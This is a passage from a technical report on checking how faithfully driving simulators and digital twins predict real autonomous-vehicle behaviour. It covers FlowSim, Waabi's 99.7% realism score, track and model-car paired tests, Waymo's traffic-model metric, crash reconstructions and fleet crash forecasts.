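Once Lin and colleagues let UniAD's decisions move the car, its error grew substantially the further ahead they measured it. They attribute this more to the model than to the images. A small mistake puts the car somewhere UniAD's training data did not cover, and UniAD then makes a larger one. AETHER's results partly support this explanation. UniAD's driving score, the measure from the previous section, was 0.515 when it started on the recorded path and 0.253 when it started three metres to the side, although it kept nearly all its detection ability over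 that range. Li and colleagues caution that other perception outputs may have got worse. Image quality can also matter in closed loop, since VAD completed 42% of its route with the restorer and 10% without it.

### Simulating the software's internal representation

Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlowSim*, a study from BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, that a simulator only has to reproduce an end-to-end model's internal representation of images, not the images themselves. The model's first stage, the encoder, converts images into this representation, and later stages compute detections and plans from it.

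UniAD represents the car's surroundings as a grid of numbers, seen from above. FlowSim starts from the grid that UniAD's encoder produced for a real logged frame and shifts it to match the car's movement. It then predicts the remaining changes from the map and the positions, sizes and speeds of other road users. UniAD's later stages then run unmodified on the result. The team scores FlowSim by how closely UniAD's outputs match those it produces from the real images, even where UniAD is wrong, because a faithful simulator should reproduce UniAD's mistakes.

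Half a second after the real frame, UniAD's plans from FlowSim's images were 0.53 metres from its plans from real images, compared with 0.31 for SplatAD and 0.30 for DreamForge, a generative video model. UniAD also uses earlier frames, which could be real for SplatAD and DreamForge in that test but had to be simulated over longer spans. At four seconds, the difference was 0.66 metres for FlowSim, 0.61 for SplatAD and 0.99 for DreamForge. FlowSim had a clearer advantage over SplatAD in detection, where detected objects were on average 2.18 metres from the reference positions, compared with 4.65 for SplatAD. With TransFuser, FlowSim did better than OmniRe's unrepaired images on every measure at half a second, including planning (0.38 metres against 0.61). FlowSim takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step, while DreamForge takes at least 92 seconds.

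FlowSim tests planning with little compute, but it skips the encoder, where a dull jacket or low sun can cause errors. A cyclist in dark clothes and one in a reflective vest can have the same position, size and speed, so the scene description does not distinguish them. FlowSim also has to learn each encoder separately, as its developers acknowledge, so an apparent difference between two releases with different encoders may come from their simulators. All the measurements used logged traffic. The only closed-loop evidence is one 5.5-second run in which a car that stopped at a red light in the original drive keeps going, so there is no recording to compare it with.

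### From sensor errors to crashes

Outputs can also agree partly by chance. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used three perception models to compare 96 real road images with synthetic counterparts from ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, to find which parts of the picture the output depended on. In 426 of 2,880 cases (15%), the synthetic image scored relatively well on appearance and output, but the output depended on different parts of the picture. For example, a steering model might follow the lane edges in the photograph but an artefact in the sky in the synthetic copy, so its outputs would diverge if the sky changed. The 15% comes from ranking images within one set of generators, so it does not predict the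 rate in twins fitted to logs. The team's two methods for finding the parts that mattered also disagreed for two of the three models.

Comparing simulated sensor data with recordings is a good way to find weak perception, such as UniAD's trouble with rendered pedestrians, but it predicts crashes poorly because worse detection may not change how the car drives. On the 20 scenes where UniAD lost 47% of its mAP, the share of its planned positions that hit a recorded road user rose only from 7.8% on real images to 8.5% on rendered ones.

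A low average error can also hide a single dangerous frame. At the example junction, suppose the plan from the rendered images starts braking a quarter of a second later than the plan from the real ones. The two plans then differ by about 2.4 metres on average over three seconds. If the other 509 frames each differ by 0.41 metres, this one raises the overall ADE only from 0.410 to 0.414 metres. Yet the delay uses up the car's entire 3-metre margin, and the car stops at the edge of the cyclist's path.

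## Driving the same software on the road and in the twin

A paired test compares a real drive with a simulated one by the same software release, and is the most direct way to learn whether a twin's errors change what the car does. At the example junction, engineers could pull a dummy cyclist across the road on a rail, record the real car braking for it, rebuild the scene from the log and let the same release drive in the copy. The result reflects the combined effects of the camera images, detection, planning, computer delay and tyre grip.

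A single matching pair of real and simulated runs can mislead because errors can cancel. On the wet street, the twin modelled the road as dry, which made the stopping distance from 12 metres per second 5.4 metres too short. If the twin also renders the cyclist so dull that the software reacts 0.45 seconds late, the delay adds 5.4 metres, and the simulated car stops in the right place despite both errors. At 15 metres per second the errors no longer cancel. The real car needs 37.5 metres to stop and the simulated one 35.8. Developers therefore need many pairs, at different speeds and in different conditions.

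### Why equal totals are not enough

Comparing overall statistics, such as how often the car brakes hard in simulation and on the road, is easier than matching individual situations, but the statistics can agree even when the causes differ. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives the example of a truck that might brake hard in simulation because its software sees pedestrians who aren't there in a crowded scene, and on the highway because it mistakes a piece of burst tyre for an obstacle. Urtasun's company, Waabi, promotes matching individual situations instead, but the argument is sound.

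Suppose a fleet records 1,000 situations and the real car brakes hard in 20 of them. The twin also brakes hard in 20, so the totals match. Comparing each real drive with its simulation might show that only two of the hard stops occur in both. The twin would then have missed 18 real hard stops and produced 18 that didn't happen on the road, and an engineer using it to find the cause of the real ones would mostly study the wrong scenes.

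Overall statistics are still useful for checking simulated traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, simulated human drivers on a copy of the Mcity test track. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The close match supports the traffic model, but it doesn't show that an ADS would make the same decisions among the simulated drivers as among real ones.

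### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi cites a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. Engineers pick a moment from a self-driving truck's recorded highway drive and rebuild the scene as the simulator's starting state. The software release that drove the truck then drives in closed loop among simulated road users that react to it. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi does this for many thousands of snippets of about 20 seconds each, because no simulator can reproduce complex interactions for much longer. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs on-road events with simulations in a similar way, using 2 seconds of replay followed by 8 seconds in closed loop. Waabi's simulator also imitates the truck's gear shifts and the time its computer takes to process each sensor's data.

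Each snippet yields two paths, one real and one simulated. Waabi scores them with the formula

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun doesn't say in the article what the distance is relative to. In the TTNews interview, however, Urtasun said that when a truck at 30 metres per second advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict positions to within 10 centimetres. That is an error of 0.33%, which matches the score, so the gap between the paths must be relative to the distance driven.

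In 20 seconds at that speed, a truck covers 600 metres. If Waabi divides the average gap by the length of the whole path, a score of 99.7% means that the simulated truck is 1.8 metres from the real one on average. If it divides each gap by the distance covered so far, the gap reaches 1.8 metres only at the end. Either way, the score doesn't distinguish gaps along the lane from sideways gaps. A gap of 1.8 metres along the lane is 0.06 seconds of driving, which is excellent, but the same gap sideways is half the width of a US highway lane, enough to put a truck well into the next lane.

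Dividing by distance also makes a serious mistake look small. Suppose the real truck brakes for two seconds midway through a snippet, slowing from 30 to 22 metres per second, but the simulated truck doesn't brake. By the end, the two trucks are 72 metres apart. The average gap is about 16 metres on a path of 528 metres, so the snippet still scores 96.9%. If one snippet in a hundred had this error and the rest scored 99.73%, the overall score would be 99.7%.

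Waabi has published five examples, all ordinary highway manoeuvres:

- changing lanes to give room to a vehicle on the shoulder (99.8%)
- letting other vehicles merge (99.7%)
- changing lanes for merging traffic (99.3%)
- taking an exit ramp (99.3%)
- passing a slow truck (99.0%)

TTNews reports that the full set includes hard braking, but Waabi hasn't published separate scores for it. Separate scores matter because a gentle lane change uses little of the tyres' grip, so a simulator with the wrong grip would still get the path nearly right. In an emergency stop, the same error could affect whether the truck hits something.

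If the paths match across many situations, Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025), a company has basically proven that "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". But in the same interview Urtasun said that a severe accident or similar exposure happens only about once every 10 million miles, which is the reason for simulating. Paired drives in ordinary traffic therefore contain almost none of the events that the simulator is supposed to reproduce. A match shows the simulator's accuracy only in situations that Waabi's trucks have met, and applying the result more widely means assuming that the simulator is equally accurate in emergencies.

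Waabi also chose the situations, ran the tests and calculated the score itself. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, told TTNews that a 99.7% match would be a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details. Urtasun responds by calling on competitors to publish their own figures, and says that the simulation is a very important part of Waabi's safety evidence but "not the only evidence". Waabi has at least published a figure that others can question, whereas Axios noted in 2026 that other companies don't share comparable measurements.

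The score alone has not been enough to put the trucks on the road. In 2025 Waabi planned to remove its human drivers by the end of that year. In September 2026 the company expected deployment across the southern US by the next year, after Volvo had completed its technical validation (Nichols, 2026, *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*). By December the trucks were hauling cement for data centres in Texas (Nichols, 2026, *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*).

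### Rerunning simulated failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their partners looked for failures in a twin first and then tried to reproduce them with a real car. They built a 3D copy of the streets in part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, from lidar data and photographs they collected while driving there. The real car was a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

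In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and then walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They simulated 1,294 combinations and counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. They picked two unsafe cases, three safe ones close to the failures and two clearly safe ones to test on the real road, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across. The team made 23 runs across the seven cases.

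The twin predicted that eight of the track runs would be unsafe. Five were, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. It predicted that 15 would be safe, and 14 were. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in the twin.

In five track runs of one test case, the real car's closest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The team therefore took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The simulator was deterministic, but Apollo or its connection to the simulator was not, so the five simulated drives also differed. On a measure that combines metres and seconds, the simulated drives were on average 0.2 to 0.4 from each other and 0.9 to 1.4 from the real drive, so chance variation in the software explains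 only part of the gap between simulation and reality. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

A fair paired test needs a baseline for how much real drives vary. If two real drives through the same situation end a metre apart, nobody can expect the twin to come closer than that to either one. Waabi's article gives no such figure for its trucks.

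Fremont and colleagues also traced the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo's planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened in the remaining run, after Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The team didn't trace causes in the twin, so a failure that recurred on the track may have had a different cause in the twin, as in Urtasun's example of the hard stops.

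### Small cars and their twins

Track tests with full-size cars are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs. Academic teams have therefore run larger comparisons with model cars.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks steered the car along its lane. In 50 undisturbed laps each, the steering angles in the twin and in reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's positions in the lane were not. Comparing only the steering angles would have suggested that the twin was faithful.

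The team then degraded the camera images with blur, noise, fog and similar effects and drove 285 matched pairs of real and simulated laps. In 58% of the pairs, both cars failed equally badly or neither failed. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. Deliberate attacks on the network, which add a small, calculated pattern to the images, affected the simulated car more. It did worse in 16 of 36 pairs and the real car in none, probably because the simulator's clean images are easier to manipulate.

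The study is a flawed paired test because the team trained each network twice, once on simulator images and once on images from the real track, so the two cars ran different versions of the software. Some of the disagreement between the cars may come from the difference in training.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed that difference by running the same software on the same workstation in every setting. They tested an end-to-end network, trained on real camera images, and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor. Each drove a model car around obstacles in up to four settings:

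- In real driving, the car, the room and the obstacles were all physical.
- In software-only tests, everything was simulated.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved across the real floor, but the software received simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and a program drew virtual obstacles into their data.

The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track. In three further combinations of system and course, no run failed in any setting.

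| System and course | Real driving | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The software-only twin was too strict in one case and too lenient in another. In the twin, the end-to-end network failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and the modular system passed on a course where half the real runs failed. A safety margin that allowed for one kind of error would therefore have made the other worse.

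In the software-only twin, the car travelled 30% farther than the real one on the same throttle commands and turned 45% more tightly to the left. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which put the real car on the real floor, almost eliminated both errors, but the end-to-end network still left the track in all five runs because it was driving on simulated images. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded. The real failures had therefore come from perception, which the twin had made too easy.

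These results come from one car, two rooms and a simulator whose images were not photorealistic, as the team acknowledges. A scene fitted to recorded images might have misled the end-to-end network less. Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution in their 2026 mapping of the field that small-scale physical driving does not by itself establish what a full-size vehicle would do. The study is best read as showing that both kinds of error can occur in the same twin, not as an estimate of how often they occur in a commercial one.

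### Real vehicles among virtual traffic

Mixed reality, which matched the real failure count in every combination, has also been used with full-size vehicles. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how Waabi drives a real truck on a closed track while a version of its simulator runs on the truck's computer. Within a few milliseconds, the simulator alters the incoming lidar and camera data to add virtual cars, pedestrians, animals or roadworks. The driving software brakes or steers the real truck in response, and the virtual road users respond to its movements. Waabi says it has relied on the method for more than two years. It can stage a drunk driver heading straight for the truck without endangering anyone, and repeat the scene with each new software release.

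A test bench can combine a real vehicle with a simulated road. *From Code to Road* (Wu, Kirchner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Munich and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, describes one built around a Volkswagen ID Buzz. The researchers removed the van's wheels and connected its axles to a machine that imitates road resistance. The van stays in place while its motor, brakes and steering work, and its movements control a virtual van in CARLA. The driving software can use simulated sensors or one real camera. In an emergency-braking test, a person stood in front of the real camera, a copy of the person appeared on the virtual road, and both vans braked.

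The six parts of a test from the report's first section show how the three set-ups differ.

| Part | Waabi's truck on a track | Volkswagen on a bench | Model car in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Real track, with virtual additions | Simulated | Real track |
| Actors | Simulated | Simulated, or copied from a real person | Simulated obstacles |
| Perception | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | Simulated, or one real camera | Real sensor data with virtual objects added |
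| Localisation | Real | Simulated | External tracking cameras |
| Actuation | Real | Real vehicle, imitated road forces | Real, at small scale |
| Control computer | Real | Separate computer standing in for the car's own | Workstation |

Unlike a track, the bench needs someone to set the road's friction, so a bench set to a dry road would produce the same misleading stop at the wet junction as a purely virtual test. The simulation can also hide the effect of slow calculations, because the virtual van moves only after the software has finished them. The real camera delivered five images a second, so a van moving at 12 metres per second travels 2.4 metres between images. Wu, Kirchner and colleagues kept the van within 5 centimetres of the lane centre on average, but they measured this in simulation and leave the comparison with road driving to future work.

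On a track, the weak point is the virtual objects. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco checked how well the obstacles they drew into the camera image lined up with real ones in the same places. With two obstacles, the drawn and real outlines overlapped by 75% at a distance of 40 centimetres and by 29% at 160 centimetres. On a full-size vehicle, a similar misalignment could place a distant virtual cyclist slightly off the path, and the software might brake later than it would for a real one. Waabi has not published a comparison of how its trucks react to virtual and real road users.

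Some teams bypass the car's perception. Liu and colleagues did this when they drove a real Lincoln at Mcity among virtual traffic, using Autoware, another open-source driving system. In pure simulation, Autoware had crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver, and had passed six of 14 tests of basic driving skills. The crashes in the track test were consistent with the simulated ones. This agreement is evidence about planning and vehicle dynamics in Autoware, but not about whether the car would have seen the other vehicles. The simulation also revealed a bug nobody had been looking for, which made Autoware stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Autoware's developers fixed it after the team reported it.

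### Counting both kinds of error

Paired tests let a team measure two kinds of error in a twin. The false-alarm rate is the share of failures in the twin that don't recur in reality. The missed-failure rate is the share of passes in the twin that are failures in reality. Published studies report the following counts.

| Study | Failed in the twin but passed in reality | Passed in the twin but failed in reality |
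|---|---|---|
| Full-size car, hesitating pedestrian (2020) | 3 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Model car, degraded images (2021) | about 18 of 199 | 25 of 86 |
| Model car, software-only twin (2025) | 5 of 5 | 7 of 24 |

These counts can't be averaged into a rate for twins in general. The teams chose their tests to provoke failures, and several rows count repeated runs of the same few cases. Even if the runs were independent and representative, one missed failure in 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 32%.

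A twin can miss more failures than it finds, even when the cases it labels safe fail much less often in reality than those it labels unsafe. In the 2020 study, about 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If the track results applied to all of them, 16 of the unsafe cases would be real failures, but so would one in 15 of the safe cases, or about 85. The twin would have found only 16 of about 101 real failures. This estimate is too pessimistic, because ten of the 15 "safe" track runs were deliberately close to the failures. But if only one safe case in 100 failed in reality, the twin would miss about 13 failures while finding 16.

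To measure the false-alarm rate, engineers can rerun each simulated failure on a track or look for similar scenes in existing recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the Berkeley team, presents a program for searching recordings. An engineer describes the simulated failure in a formal language, and the program finds matching scenes in a labelled set of real sensor data. The driving software is then run on those scenes to see whether it still fails. This can expose a perception failure that only simulated images cause, but because the check is open-loop, it can't show whether the car would have recovered.

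The missed-failure rate is harder to measure, because engineers have to check the twin's passes on the road, and there are far more passes than failures. By the formula used for fatal crashes at the start of the report, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one pass in 1,000 fails on the road takes about 3,000 real runs without a failure. At 25 runs per half-day, that is 120 half-days for one scenario with one software release. The runs also have to include dangerous situations, since a pass in the twin is rarely wrong when the road is empty. A real failure there is a crash. Teams can make these runs safe with dummies and virtual road users, but then part of the test is artificial again.

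Engineers can't tell from the twin which passed tests to doubt. They vary what they have modelled, such as a cyclist's speed, but a missed failure often comes from something they haven't modelled, such as a patch of spilled diesel or a reflection in a wet road.

Stocco and colleagues found a partial solution to this. They ran each simulated image through the steering network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured its uncertainty by the spread of the outputs. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in the twin, they selected those with above-median uncertainty for a real test. This cut the number of real laps by 51% and still caught 21 of the 25 failures the twin had missed.

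## Checking twins against what fleets experienced

A fleet on public roads encounters and records far more situations than a test team can stage. Developers can use these records to check whether simulated road users behave like real ones, to reconstruct crashes, and to compare the number of events a twin predicted with the number that happened. But developers can't control what the fleet encounters, and it rarely encounters the events that matter most for safety.

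### Scoring simulated road users

A log shows only one of the things a road user might have done. A driver who waited for a gap in traffic might have gone ahead on another day, so a realistic simulator should sometimes produce a driver who goes ahead. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour.

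Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains how the challenge scores this. A traffic model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each road user and each moment, the scoring program makes a histogram of the 32 simulated values of a feature, such as speed. It then looks up the probability p that the histogram gives to the value in the log. The score for feature *j* is

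m_j = exp( (1/N) Σ log p_j )

where the sum covers all N combinations of road user and moment. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which a few very small values can pull down sharply. The overall score is a weighted mean, M = Σ w_j m_j, of ten features. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and the same two for turning), three describe other road users (collisions, distance to the nearest one, time to collision), and three describe the road (leaving it, distance to its edge, running a red light).

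Even a perfect simulator scores well below 1. Suppose 60% of drivers at a junction wait for an oncoming car and 40% turn in front of it. A perfect simulator reproduces that split, so p is 0.6 when the logged driver waited and 0.4 when the driver turned, which averages about 0.5. A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean the traffic is 79% realistic, and the score is mainly useful for ranking models.

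In January 2026, SMART-R1, a refinement of the SMART traffic model, had the highest score on the 2025 version of the metric, at 0.786, according to Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party copy of the results. Several other entries listed there were within 0.002 of it. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but keeps the leaderboard open. The 2023 winner, *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.517, but Waymo has since changed how it measures speed, collisions and time to collision, so the 2023 and 2025 scores are not comparable. On the 2024 version, the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

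Simulated drivers can score higher and still collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Simulated drivers that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored at most 0.725 but collided less often.

Crashes hardly affect the score. At the human rate of about 3 crashes per million miles, a car that drives for eight seconds at 12 metres per second has roughly a one in 5.6 million chance of crashing. The logged value of the collision feature is therefore almost always "no collision". A model whose cars crashed at a thousand times the human rate would still score about 0.9998 on that feature, compared with 1.0000 for a perfect model.

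Rare behaviour that leads to crashes also barely affects the score. If 20 of every 10,000 cyclists at the example junction ride through the red light, a perfect simulator would show no such cyclist in 94% of its sets of 32 futures. A simulator whose cyclists always stopped would therefore score almost the same. The red-light feature would not show the difference either, because it counts only vehicles.

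As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, each entrant also controls the ego vehicle, so the challenge can't show how traffic would respond to a particular ADS. Its rules require the ego vehicle and other road users to choose their movements separately at each step, but the score rewards an ego vehicle that drives like the logged one.

### Fitting the crash rate

To model crashes directly, Yan, Zou and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained a neural network on recorded vehicle paths (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023). They added two more models to refine how it generates dangerous encounters, so that these would occur about as often as in real traffic.

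Liu and colleagues, from the same group, use a more explicit method in their later simulator. They found that a model fitted to ordinary driving may not produce the right number of crashes, because the data contain so few. They therefore gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. After each run they compare the crashes with real statistics and adjust the errors. The expected frequency of crash type *k* is

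R̂_k = Σ_i A_k,i I_i

where A_k,i is the contribution of human error *i* to that crash type, and I_i is the factor by which they will scale the error's probability. They choose the factors that bring all the crash types closest to the real frequencies, limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat. For example, if overlooking the car ahead produces 0.8 rear-end crashes per million miles and the real figure is 1.2, they make that error 1.5 times as likely.

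The team tuned the simulator to crash statistics, so the close match with Michigan's crash rate described in the previous section shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulator could predict a rate it was not tuned to. A stricter test would tune the errors on one town's crashes and then predict another town's.

A twin can also produce the right number of crashes from the wrong causes. In the crash research that Liu and colleagues cite, 41% of the errors are recognition failures and 33% are bad decisions, but in their simulator dangerous events start when a driver overlooks a neighbouring vehicle. A driver who overlooks the ego vehicle pulls out without hesitating, while one who misjudges a gap may stop halfway across. An ADS might handle one of these situations much better than the other.

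### Rebuilding fatal crashes

Crash records also allow a more specific test, which is to rebuild a real collision and replace one of the drivers with the ADS. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, did this for Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's robotaxis were already operating. They found 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and used 72, excluding, for example, those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or in places where the road no longer matched Waymo's map.

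An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle had moved, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' data recorders. Its engineers didn't know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. Waymo then put each crash into its simulator, which contained a 3D map of the location and a model of the sensors, and ran the software it planned to use on the road in February 2021.

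If the original driver was speeding by 20 mph, an ADS that starts in the same place and keeps to the limit arrives later and misses the crash without having to react. The researchers therefore moved its starting position so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The simulated human never braked or swerved, even if the real one had, which made the test harder for the ADS.

The ADS replaced 52 drivers who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and 39 who had to respond to someone else.

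| Role of the replaced driver | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 of 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not repeat crashes caused by speeding and red-light running. Scanlon and colleagues note that the result doesn't show whether an ADS might cause new kinds of crash. Waymo, for example, later issued a recall because its cars had driven into closed construction lanes, an error that human crash records would be a poor guide to.

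The second row is more informative, but it depends on details that police reports rarely contain. The reconstructions mostly leave out uninvolved traffic, so parked vans and passing trucks rarely block the simulated sensors. The sensor model reproduces average performance, so it leaves out moments when the sensors perform unusually badly. The real speeds and positions were uncertain, but the team ran only one version of each crash, except where it didn't know the timing of a traffic light.

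Photographs and data recorders can show whether the rebuilt crash matches the real one, but no record exists of what the ADS would have done. Waymo's own researchers produced that part of the result with Waymo's simulator. Reconstructing a real crash therefore doesn't test the twin's most important prediction.

### An attentive human as the yardstick

Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, so outperforming them is a low standard. Waymo therefore also uses NIEON, a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the ADS with NIEON on the 16 Chandler crashes in which the ADS, as the responding driver, had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The ADS avoided 12 and NIEON avoided 10. Including the reduced severity of the crashes that still happened, the ADS removed 93% of the serious-injury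 risk and NIEON removed 84%.

The ADS avoided only two more crashes than the modelled attentive human. If they were equally good and differed in only two cases, both cases would favour the ADS a quarter of the time by chance. The human model also starts with the ADS's approach speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. An ADS that approached a blind corner too fast would be compared with a simulated human who was also driving too fast.

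The human model needs testing too, and near-crashes are good for this because a recording shows when the real driver braked. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested two models of a "competent and careful" driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. They used 38 recordings in which a slower car cut in front of a volunteer driver. In each, they replaced the driver's braking with constant speed and let the model respond.

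One model begins to react when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. It generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed three times. The other model generally braked much earlier than people did. An ADS would look better than it should when compared with the first model, and worse than it should when compared with the second. The consistent difference in braking time is stronger evidence of inaccuracy than the three crashes, because every driver in the sample had avoided a crash, and an accurate model of typical drivers might fail to do so in a few of these cases.

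Waymo's newest human model, ReD, has passed a harder test than either of these. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated driver who expects others to follow the rules and builds up "surprise" when they don't. When the surprise passes a threshold, the driver chooses a new plan, such as braking or swerving. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand for two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. With the same parameters, the model also reproduced how people in a driving simulator had reacted to a car that failed to yield at an intersection. None of the three situations involves a pedestrian. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, but Waymo (2026) has released the code for research, so others can test the model.

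### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she had come out from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

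Waymo did not name the model or give its inputs in its post. The model was probably not ReD, because the journal accepted the ReD paper only in May. If it was NIEON, the simulated human also approached at 17 mph.

By a rough calculation, if both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human hits the girl at 14 mph rather than Waymo's 6 mph because the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later. If the human had approached at 12 mph because children were arriving at school, then with the same delay the car would have hit her at about 2 mph, slower than Waymo's did. Waymo's comparison may be right about reaction time, but it doesn't show that a careful human would have done worse.

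NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, confirms the 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, and the car was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The report gives no impact speed and does not mention the 14 mph estimate. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. A model that copies the car's approach speed can't be used to determine this.

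### Forecasts that mileage can test

A more direct check is to have the twin predict how often something will happen before the fleet drives the miles. Suppose a developer's twin predicts 0.8 minor collisions per million miles for a new release, or 8 over 10 million miles. If the forecast is right and collisions happen independently, the chance of seeing exactly *k* collisions is e^(−8) 8^k / k!, and the chance of seeing 13 or more is about 6%.

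Thirteen collisions, about 60% more than predicted, would therefore be only weak evidence against the twin. The same percentage excess over more miles would be much stronger evidence. If the twin is accurate and predicts 16 collisions over 20 million miles, the chance of 26 or more is about 1.3%. If it predicts 80 over 100 million miles, the chance of 130 or more is less than one in a million.

The test can also miss a bad forecast. Suppose the developer rejects the forecast if the fleet has 14 or more collisions in 10 million miles, which would happen only 3% of the time if the forecast were right. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the fleet would still have 13 or fewer about 27% of the time.

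Ten million miles is a realistic distance for checking forecasts of frequent events. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would cover it in five weeks, before many software updates had changed the system being forecast. Forecasts of severe crashes are much harder to check. At Waymo's published rate of 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, the fleet would have to drive 800 million miles to expect 8 of them, about three times Waymo's total driverless miles through June 2026.

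The forecast also has to match where the fleet drives. If the twin predicts 0.6 collisions per million miles in one city and 1.2 in another, the combined forecast is 0.9 for equal mileage but 1.05 if three-quarters of the miles are in the second city. The developer should publish a rate for each city and kind of road in advance, then weight the rates by the miles driven. If it sets the rates afterwards, it can adjust them until they fit, as Liu and colleagues deliberately did with human errors.

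No developer appears to have published such a comparison. Waymo publishes the outcomes, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. But Waymo's crash statistics compare the fleet with human drivers, not with its simulator's predictions. Waabi's 99.7% comes from comparing the paths of individual trucks and isn't a forecast of how often anything will happen.

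This gap is surprising because Waymo already has most of what it would need to close it. It could test forecasts of hard braking or minor contacts, which happen often enough to check within weeks. Accurate forecasts would not prove that the simulator predicts fatal crashes, but badly wrong ones would make it hard to trust on rare events.

### What fleet records leave out

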